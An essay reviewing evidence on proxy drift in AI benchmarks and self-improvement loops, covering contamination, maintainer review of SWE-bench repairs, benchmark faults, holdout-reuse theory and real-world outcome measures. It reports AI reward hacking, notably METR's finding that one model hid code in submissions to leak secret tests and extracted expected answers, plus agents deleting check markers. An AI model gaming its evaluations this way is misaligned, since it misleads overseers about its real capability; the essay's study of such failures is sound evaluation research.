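Language models are trained on text from the internet, which may include the test questions and answers, a problem that image classifiers mostly avoided. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and matched them to the originals in number of steps and size of answers.

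The new problems in GSM1k closely matched the old ones. Human annotators who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another group solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in fifteen minutes, so harder questions could not explain why a model did worse on GSM1k.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Several families, including Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models, did worse on the new problems at nearly every size. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to lose more. Even these models had real ability, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems. The leading models, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, lost little or nothing.

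Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that stronger models learned to reason well enough that leaked answers no longer mattered. They point to Mistral Large, the only Mistral model without a gap, since the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. The problems may also have been too easy to show a gap. The top models solved more than 95% of GSM8k, and a model that can solve most of these problems by reasoning has few points left to gain by memorising. The result shows that the leading models could do school mathematics, but it gives little evidence about drift on tests at the edge of their ability.

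The clearest sign of Goodhart's law came from lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, many of which did substantially worse on GSM1k. A survey of well-known models would have missed this. The lesser-known models are also the group most like those an automatic gate would pass, since they owed their prominence to their scores.

### What maintainers would accept

These retests all changed the questions but kept the form of the original task. Real work is also judged by a different standard. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a study of how much that difference matters for SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the benchmark on which the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved. The benchmark accepts a repair to a software project if it passes automated tests. The people who maintain the project also care whether the code is readable,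 follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 repairs written by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They didn't know which repairs came from an AI. For each one, they said whether they would add it to the project or ask for changes, and why.

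Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the automated score was still 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' on average (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke other parts of the software or did not fix the reported problem. Also counting repairs that were at least 80% of the way to acceptance made little difference to the gap.

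This is strong evidence of a gap in level, but the evidence on slope is weak. The maintainers' scores rose by 9.6 points a year less than the automated ones, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could easily be chance. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster. Even a confirmed difference of 9.6 points a year would show only that the slope was below 1, not that it was falling.

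METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks do not vary much in length.

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
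| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

From the first model to the last, the automated horizon doubled 3.6 times and the maintainers' horizon doubled twice, a transfer fraction of about 0.55. But if the series had ended with GPT-5, the fraction would be zero. METR says the automated horizon clearly overstates the level, but that it can't draw a confident conclusion about the trend.

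The gap in level may exaggerate what the models lack. Each agent submitted one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human developer would revise the code and resubmit it. METR says it is not claiming a fundamental limit on capability, and expects that better instructions could resolve many of the problems. The maintainers also reviewed fixes for old issues without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human fixes. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap could be quite different for current models.

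These excuses do not apply to a self-improvement loop, however. If its gate accepts code because the tests pass, the loop builds on that code as it is, including repairs that broke something else.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Companies judge AI by how much work their engineers complete as well as by benchmark scores, and both measures are proxies. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a public target for its engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review, and merging adds it to the product.

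He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analyzed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise would have happened without AI, so they compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. About 12% came at once, and the rest built up as developers used the tools more.

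The size of the effect is uncertain. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so more productive developers may have used it more. Two alternative methods gave much smaller average effects of adoption, about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. The company also paid for unlimited use and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

Goodhart's law could easily have applied here, since engineers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The engineers also didn't pad the count with routine maintenance, since new features and bug fixes rose faster than pull requests overall. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The count barely changed when the company announced the target, which is when people gaming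 the measure would probably have started.

The company's code review did change. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests merged in April 2026 had therefore passed a weaker human check than those merged in early 2025, even though nobody had gamed the count. In a self-improvement loop, faster proposals would put the same pressure on the gate by leaving less outside scrutiny for each one.

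So far the weaker check has not caused visible damage. Reversals of merged changes did not rise as a share of the total, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these signals miss many defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. They also could not measure what the additional code accomplished.

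The gains became more expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per developer on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose about twentyfold while pull requests rose 1.7-fold, so the cost per pull request increased more than tenfold. Part of that increase reflects a switch from another tool whose costs are not in the figures. The pattern is still consistent with a tax, in which each further gain takes much more computing power than the last.

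### From written code to released software

A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed the gains from writing code through to publishing software. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. The one-year gap kept the comparison group free of people who were using AI without leaving a public trace.

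Developers who had adopted every generation of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (recorded batches of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions of a program that others can use). The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or people need time to find them.

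The results for successive tools allow a rough test of the slope. The last column below is the number of doublings in releases divided by the number of doublings in lines of code.

| AI tool | Lines of code | Releases | Doublings in releases per doubling in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +10% | 0.08 |
| Agents working alongside the developer | +741% | +20% | 0.09 |
| All tools together, including unattended agents | +1,630% | +30% | 0.09 |

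The fraction is very low, but it did not fall as the tools improved. When calculated from commits instead of lines, the fraction declines slightly, from 0.31 for autocomplete to 0.25 for all tools together. Both calculations are weak evidence, because most developers publish no releases and those who took up autocomplete in 2022 were more active than later adopters. They do show how a huge gap in level can coexist with a roughly steady slope.

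Demirer and colleagues don't attribute the shortfall to bad code. They explain it by the human work that still has to follow, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and this human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model with a single stage is

$$Y = \left(sX^{-3} + (1-s)H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

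where $Y$ is finished output, $X$ is the code that AI helps to produce, $H$ is human effort at the next stage, and $s$ is the weight on code. All three quantities start at 1. If the weights are equal, doubling the code raises finished output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

This is a ceiling, but proxy drift does not cause it. Even if the code were exactly as good as its score suggests, finished output would still stall while $H$ stayed fixed. The ceiling rises as soon as AI takes over some of the reviewing and launching. The gap between commits and releases is therefore not direct evidence that AI's coding ability is an illusion. A laboratory that automates only the writing of code should also expect its overall progress to rise far less than its code output.

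### Would a fast automated loop follow the same record?

The record of progress by human researchers mostly supports the view that proxy drift taxes improvement rather than capping it. Whether the same would hold for an automated loop depends on why people overfitted so little.

Speed alone matters less than one might expect, because a test becomes less reliable as more attempts are scored on it, however quickly they are made. The largest Kaggle competitions scored far more attempts than any of the self-improvement runs described earlier, which tried about a hundred candidates. If many candidates can each solve exactly half of all problems of some kind, a gate that picks the top scorer is choosing by luck alone.

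| Test size | Luckiest of 1,000 candidates | Luckiest of a million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 questions | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 200 questions | 61% | 67% |

On the large test, choosing from a thousand times more candidates adds less than one point of false progress. The risk is much greater on the small test, which is closer in size to the tests used in current loops. The Darwin Gödel Machine chose its strongest agents on 200 tasks or fewer, because each attempt by a coding agent is expensive.

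This calculation assumes that candidates do not learn from earlier scores. Human researchers do learn from them, and Recht and colleagues offer two explanations for why the test still remained largely reliable. One is that researchers made limited use of the test. Theorists have shown that a test can stay reliable through a very large number of attempts if each attempt reveals little about it, and the research community may have met this condition unintentionally. A loop's designers could enforce it by giving the proposing system only a private verdict or a rounded score. A system that reads detailed test logs after every attempt, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, learns far more from each one.

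The other explanation is that human researchers submitted a narrow range of candidates. Almost everyone trained similar networks on the same training images by similar methods, and none of those methods was likely to produce a model that did well on the test images and badly on others. Coding agents have less of this protection because they can write almost any program. ImageNet researchers never tried anything like the agent that deleted its check's markers or the "compiler" that looked up its answers. The Higgs team used ordinary methods but automated part of the tuning, and it still overfitted.

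Human progress was also checked regularly against the outside world. Other groups applied successful methods to their own problems, customers complained about products, and researchers moved on to new benchmarks when old ones stopped being useful. A closed loop could make thousands of selections between such checks. The number of selections per outside check is the useful measure for predicting drift, and an automated loop could go well beyond the human record on it within weeks. The fall in reward hacking in AIDE² suggests that this need not lead to harmful drift, but that result came from only seven accepted changes, while the ImageNet record covers about a decade of successive models.

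## Can new tests be made as fast as a loop wears out the old ones?

A laboratory can make a test last through far more use by giving the loop less information about its scores. Leaked answers, saturation and exploitable grading are harder to fix because they require new tasks, and designing good ones still takes human experts. Some recent benchmarks wore out within a year. So far this looks like a tax, but it could become a heavy one when the tasks that challenge the best systems take people months to complete.

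### How tests wear out

Repeated use wears out a test because every score reveals something about its questions. Answers also leak into training data. For example, the projects behind SWE-bench Verified are all public. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) thought it safe to assume that current models had trained on these projects and on later changes to their code, which include the fixes the benchmark asks for.

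A test saturates when the best systems score so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. Models can't legitimately score much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

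A test's grading may have an exploitable flaw from the first day. The loop only has to find it, so this problem doesn't depend on wear. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that an agent could score highly on several agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

Adding questions would reduce the effect of repeated use, but it wouldn't fix a grading program that gives full marks to any answer in the right format.

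### The worst case for a reused test

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, worked out how much an attacker could gain from scores alone. Suppose a test has $n$ yes-or-no questions with random answers. The attacker submits $k$ sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score at least half, and takes their majority vote on each question. These sets match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. The resulting answers would score 50% on new questions, but on the reused test they beat 50% by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

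Their proof leaves the constant open, but a short calculation supplies it. The score of a random set has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, so the sets that pass the cut beat one half by about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on average. With around $k/2$ of them voting, the expected score is

$$\Phi\left(0.56\sqrt{k/n}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + 0.23\sqrt{k/n},$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and the approximation holds while $k$ is much smaller than $n$. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the attacker reaches about 57%, which is more than four times the false progress that luck alone produced in the earlier example.

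Limiting that false gain to 2 points would take roughly 130,000 questions, or ten times that many if there were ten times as many submissions. A more patient attacker who sees exact scores could do even better by changing one answer at a time, learning all 10,000 answers from 10,001 submissions.

Ordinary data analysis can produce the same effect without an attacker. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them evenly into a training set and a held-out set. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest. The combination was over 63% accurate on the held-out set, although nothing could predict these labels better than chance. The analyst's mistake was to use the held-out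 set both to choose attributes and to compute the final score.

### Telling the loop less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new, rounded score only if a candidate beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so most failed attempts reveal only that they failed. Even without a margin, only seven or eight of 1,000 equally good candidates would beat everything before them. Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder on 4,000 labels with a voting attack adapted to its rule, and the false gain was no larger than chance would explain.

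They also prove that, for any strategy, the error in the best reported score is with high probability at most of the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. The constants matter at realistic sizes. The table below gives the scores that candidates with no real ability could reach on a test with 10,000 questions. The last column uses the full formula from the proof, with 95% confidence and the most favourable margin.

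| Scored attempts | Luck alone | Voting attack, all scores reported | Highest score the Ladder's proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 52% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 57% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 71% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 52.4% | 100% | 69% |

At 1,000 attempts, the proven limit on error is higher than the error the voting attack produces when it can see every score, so the limit is nearly useless as a forecast. The proof is still useful for showing that the limit rises slowly, by about four points between a hundred attempts and a million.

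Dwork and colleagues proposed a different rule, the reusable holdout, for people who also have a training set. It compares a candidate's results on the training and held-out sets. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning results when the budget runs out. The number of candidates it can score grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the number that overfit grows no faster than the square of that size.

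The constants are much worse here. For 1,000 questions, an error of at most 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about seven million held-out examples, even with the smallest possible budget. With 10,000 examples, it guarantees nothing. Dwork and colleagues say they never intended the values in the proof for direct use. With looser settings, their method removed the false 63% in the experiment, but the accuracies it reported could be off by up to four points. It still found a good predictor when 20 of the attributes did carry information.

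A self-improvement loop can get much of this protection if its gate gives only private pass-or-fail verdicts, but a rejection without details does little to help the proposing system work out what to fix. Blum and Hardt suggest that human analysts also get some of this protection when they check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best. That would fit the small drift that Roelofs and colleagues found.

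Running many agents at once weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, under the Ladder, the test data sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. A laboratory that ran a hundred agents against one test, and told each its own best score, might need a hundred times as many questions for the same accuracy. It would do better to have all the agents share a single best score.

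With those precautions, the number of questions needs to grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts. Repeated use alone therefore gives little reason to expect a cap. But these guarantees cover only new questions of the same kind, not abilities that the test leaves out. They also assume that the loop learns about the answers only through its scores.

### How long recent tests lasted

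Since tests also fail in the other ways, their actual lifetimes have been much shorter than the mathematics would suggest.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (2020) | 90.2% (2025) | Errors in about 6.5% of questions |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | 70.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Public solutions and faulty tests |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3%, eight months later | About 30% of tasks broken |
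| Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU | 13.4% (early 2025) | 44.7% (April 2026) | Still had room for gains |
| METR's time horizon suite | 3 hours (GPT-5, August 2025) | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | Too few long tasks |

The two SWE-bench rows show how a refresh can go wrong. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks were faulty. They had checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 invalid. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. Of these, at least 59.4%, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI encouraged developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

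OpenAI then audited the replacement, SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and retracts OpenAI's recommendation of it. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, and some instructions point towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

These faults existed from the start, but they mattered less when the best model failed three-quarters of the tasks. Once the top score reached 80.3%, the best model failed only 19.7% of the tasks, while the audit's two reviews counted 27.4% and 34.1% as broken. The model must therefore have passed broken tasks making up at least 8% of the benchmark by the first review's count, or 14% by the second's. Tests that check too little account for 4% to 9%. In the remainder, the model apparently met requirements that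 its instructions had left out or misstated, perhaps because it guessed well or had seen the original code. A loop that selected on this score would by then have been rewarding memory and luck as well as skill.

### METR's measurement ceiling

METR's time horizon was supposed to avoid saturation by covering tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. In January METR released an expanded suite, which its *February 2026 progress report* already describes as nearly saturated. In May METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

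By then, the estimates had become very sensitive to individual tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Cheating made the problem much worse. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

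| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement, but the highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest. At one doubling every four months, cheating alone would account for about a year and a half of apparent progress, and an automatic gate with no check for cheating would have recorded it as real. Keeping the tests secret did not prevent the cheating, because the model could reach the secret material while it worked. METR uses software to flag suspicious runs and then has several people review them, which is one reason an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

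METR refreshed the suite in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models complete tasks about one working week long, a length that doubles every 3.6 months. The last two accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that METR restored a usable measure about six months after its warning.

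The next refreshes will be harder. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, which a leading AI company can easily afford. Finding the programmers is more difficult, and Lee expects many would have to leave their jobs to take part.

Calendar time would eventually become a constraint too. A person working 40 hours a week puts in about 620 hours in 3.6 months, the time the horizon takes to double. Starting from a one-week horizon in November 2026, four more doublings would bring models to tasks of about that length in early 2028. After that, the horizon would double before one person could finish a task as long as the horizon. Each further doubling would also double the time that person needs, as in the invented example where every refresh takes twice as long as the last.

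That would be a bigger problem for outside observers than for the loop itself, because a gate only has to compare two versions, which doesn't require timing a human. Long tasks still slow the gate down, though. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. At five times human speed, a 620-hour task would take about five days for each candidate tested. Shorter tasks would be quicker but might miss the abilities that matter most.

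### Retraining the judge

The experiment in which Wolf and colleagues repeatedly retrained a reward model also gives some idea of how much training such a refresh takes. The best method trained each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. Using only the newest comparisons, or a sample of constant size, worked less well. The training needed for a refresh therefore rises in proportion to the number of rounds, so the tenth would take ten times as much as the first. This tax grows, but it is fairly mild because each refresh needs the same number of new comparisons.

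Combining the reward models from all rounds may work better when the models are larger. With 70 million parameters, the combinations did not match a single reward model trained on the pooled data, but with 160 million, some came close by the fourth round.

Average scores hid part of the remaining drift. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and true scores, and found that in every round the two distributions moved apart again once the language model had changed a lot. A new judge is reliable only near the answers it learned from, so a loop that takes larger steps needs new judges more often.

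The simulation also made refreshing the tests unrealistically easy, because the model standing in for human judges could judge the last round as easily as the first. People may find it harder to judge a system's answers as its ability approaches or passes their own.

Another approach is to build each new test from whatever the current model gets wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof by the institute's researchers that progress on such dynamic benchmarks can stall after a few iterations. The proof doesn't imply that progress will stall on every such benchmark, but it does mean that a steady supply of new questions is not enough to rule out a cap.

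### Tests that AI checks or writes

If AI could refresh the tests, the supply might keep up with the loop automatically. OpenAI argues that faults in evaluations have recently become easier to detect because stronger models can inspect instructions, tests and attempted solutions in much more depth.

Its audit of SWE-bench Pro supports this up to a point. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined each flagged task repeatedly, running tests and searching the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and together identified 249 as broken. The AI-assisted process found most of the broken tasks, probably with far less human labour.

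The disagreements are more worrying for a self-improvement loop. The largest was over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. The AI-assisted review was thus weakest on the kind of fault that causes the most drift, since these tests let bad changes through, whereas overly strict tests hold back good ones.

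The comparison also can't reveal what both reviews missed. The engineers reviewed only tasks the filter had flagged, and they could consult its analysis after forming their own view. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it was probably better at detecting good work that failed than bad work that passed.

Suppose a laboratory adds more AI reviewers that each miss 10% of faults, and half of the faults each one misses are missed by every similar model. Two fully independent reviewers would together miss only 1%, but these reviewers would miss at least 5% however many the laboratory added. A loop would be especially likely to produce changes with those shared faults if the proposing system and the reviewers came from the same model, because changes that looked good to one would tend to look good to the other.

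Operators could measure this overlap by planting known faults in a test and counting how many the AI reviewers find. Engineers could also re-examine a random sample of the tasks the AI passed. If the reviewers missed the faults that the loop's changes exploit far more often than other faults, the test would share the system's blind spots. Using a model from another company might reduce the overlap, but different models train on much of the same public text.

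AI has done worse at inventing tests. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Many proposals by human researchers would also fail this demanding standard, but the result suggests that inventing tests still depends on a few specialists. OpenAI also hopes that experienced software developers will build the next benchmarks, even though its own models helped find the faults in the last one.

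### What a losing race would look like

Tests wear out sooner when capability grows faster, so short lifetimes alone would not show that the replacement of old tests was falling behind. A test that covers three doublings in capability lasts 21 months if capability doubles every seven months, and 12 months if it doubles every four. A better measure is the expert labour that goes into new tests for each doubling in capability.

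If that amount stays level, or falls because AI takes over more of the checking, drift remains a tax that a growing company can easily bear. If it doubles each time and the supply of experts doesn't keep up, real gains will slow no matter how much computing power the loop has. Timing people on ever longer tasks roughly fits the second pattern, while the AI-assisted audit points to the first. Task design probably falls between them, since a specialist can often set a problem in far less time than it takes to solve.

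A rising share of faults in new tests would be an earlier warning. OpenAI's two audits found at least 16% of tasks broken in SWE-bench Verified and about 30% in SWE-bench Pro. This may not be a real rise, because the first audit covered only tasks that models often failed and the second counted more kinds of fault. To establish a trend, someone would have to audit random samples from successive benchmarks by the same method and record how many hours experts spent building each benchmark.

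## Can physical measurements and economic results replace benchmarks?

Using physical measurements and economic results avoids much of the work of writing new tests, because a clock or a sales record has no answer key that can leak. This works well for making software faster and cheaper. For most other abilities, the results come from laboratories or customers, take days to months, and are very noisy. They can show whether a product change helped, but are usually too slow to show whether a self-improvement loop has become better at improving itself.

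| Outcome | Typical wait | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running time of a program | Seconds to hours | Errors that the correctness checks don't cover |
| Live comparison of two product versions | Days to weeks | Harm to users that appears later |
| Laboratory experiment | Days to months | Skills the experiment doesn't need |
| Company revenue | Months | Which change was responsible |

### Running time and computing cost

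Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and the best programs become the basis for new proposals. One of its programs, which schedules jobs in Google's data centres, had been in use for over a year when the paper was published and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Another made an operation inside Gemini, Google's family of language models, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so it slightly reduced the time needed to train its own successors.

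These are Google's own figures, but savings like these are much harder to fake than a benchmark score. A computer that the scheduler frees can run another job, no matter how the scheduler freed it.

The difference between 23% and 1% comes from the operation's small share of training time, not from proxy drift. For both figures to hold, that share must have been about 5%, so even reducing the operation's running time to zero would have saved only about 5%. A loop would need about 69 savings of 1%, spread over many parts of the system, to halve total training time. Each measurement can be accurate and still cover very little of what the company wants.

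A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for managing cached data, work that had taken people months. It also cut extra writes in one of Google's main databases by 20%. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether the savings on training have kept growing.

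Anthropic uses the running time of code its models optimize to compare them. At release, it gives each model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

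That is a real and very large improvement at this task, but it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its main models 52 times faster. The speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Engineers had presumably removed most of the easy waste from Gemini's training code before AlphaEvolve saved another 1%.

Running time also needs a second measure, because a program can run fast without doing its task. If a change is supposed to leave the output the same, correctness checks can supply that measure, although they may miss errors. Many of the graphics-chip programs in the AIDE² experiment ran faster in isolation but crashed or lost most of their speedup in real training. If a change alters what a model learns, the laboratory still needs a benchmark to tell whether the result is better. For example, a new network design that trains in half the time is an improvement only if the resulting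 model is at least as good.

AlphaEvolve can drift when its score is less physical. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used it to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. One large run produced about 2,500 designs. The researchers typically began with a small run, compared its results on held-out measures, and worked out why those lagged behind the scores the system was optimising. They started a larger run only after this, so they were refreshing the proxy by hand before using most of the computing budget.

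Even a well-measured result may not hold at a larger scale. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Full-scale training would be the better test, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every idea.

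### Novices in a biology laboratory

Laboratory work provides evidence that fluent text cannot replace. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models helped people with almost no laboratory experience perform tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 77 randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading language models, and 76 to use only the internet. Instruments measured the results, and the assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

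The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The models had done well on biology benchmarks, in some cases better than experts, so the researchers had planned for a much larger effect, assuming success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without.

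The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Participants often struggled to get accurate answers about DNA assembly, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

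The trial doesn't show that language models are useless in laboratories, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Meeting the usual standard for statistical power would have taken roughly 400 people in each group. The trial is also weak evidence about newer models, since most participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the final weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case at the frontier. Expert users, or an AI system controlling automated equipment, might do much better.

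Completing the whole sequence is the most important outcome in the trial, but nine successes in eight weeks provide very little information. The researchers learned more from intermediate steps. The group with models was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, all except the final step in DNA assembly. A self-improvement loop scored on such steps would get a faster signal, but it could also learn to complete early steps in ways that don't lead to a finished product.

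Robots may provide faster physical feedback. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese-language overview of self-improving AI, says that a system called Motus2 carries out prediction, evaluation and updates to its own behaviour on real robots. Many robots can practise at once, so money can shorten the wait for feedback on a simple task such as picking up an object. In experiments that depend on growing cells, more incubators allow more experiments but don't make the cells divide any faster.

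### Live tests on customers

Large online services can test changes on real users within days. They show one version to some users and another version to the rest, then compare what the two groups do.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop at YouTube in which a fast agent runs about a hundred experiments a week on changes to the video recommendation model and scores them on existing data. A slower agent sends the most promising changes to live tests with users, which take days or weeks. The fast agent also reads the results of past live tests, so it can avoid changes that looked good on existing data but failed with users.

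Wang and colleagues list live results for nine changes that the system found. Six produced statistically significant gains of 0.03% to 0.08% in a site-wide measure of success. On average, the gains were larger than those from 64% of the changes that engineers had launched by the usual methods in the previous six months. So the system was competitive with human engineers on an outcome that matters to the company, even though each gain was tiny.

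The apparent result still depended on the choice of live measure. One change to the model's design raised the measure for its own part of YouTube by 0.12% but had no detectable effect across the whole site. Users may have moved their time from one part to another. A loop that used only the local measure would have recorded a gain.

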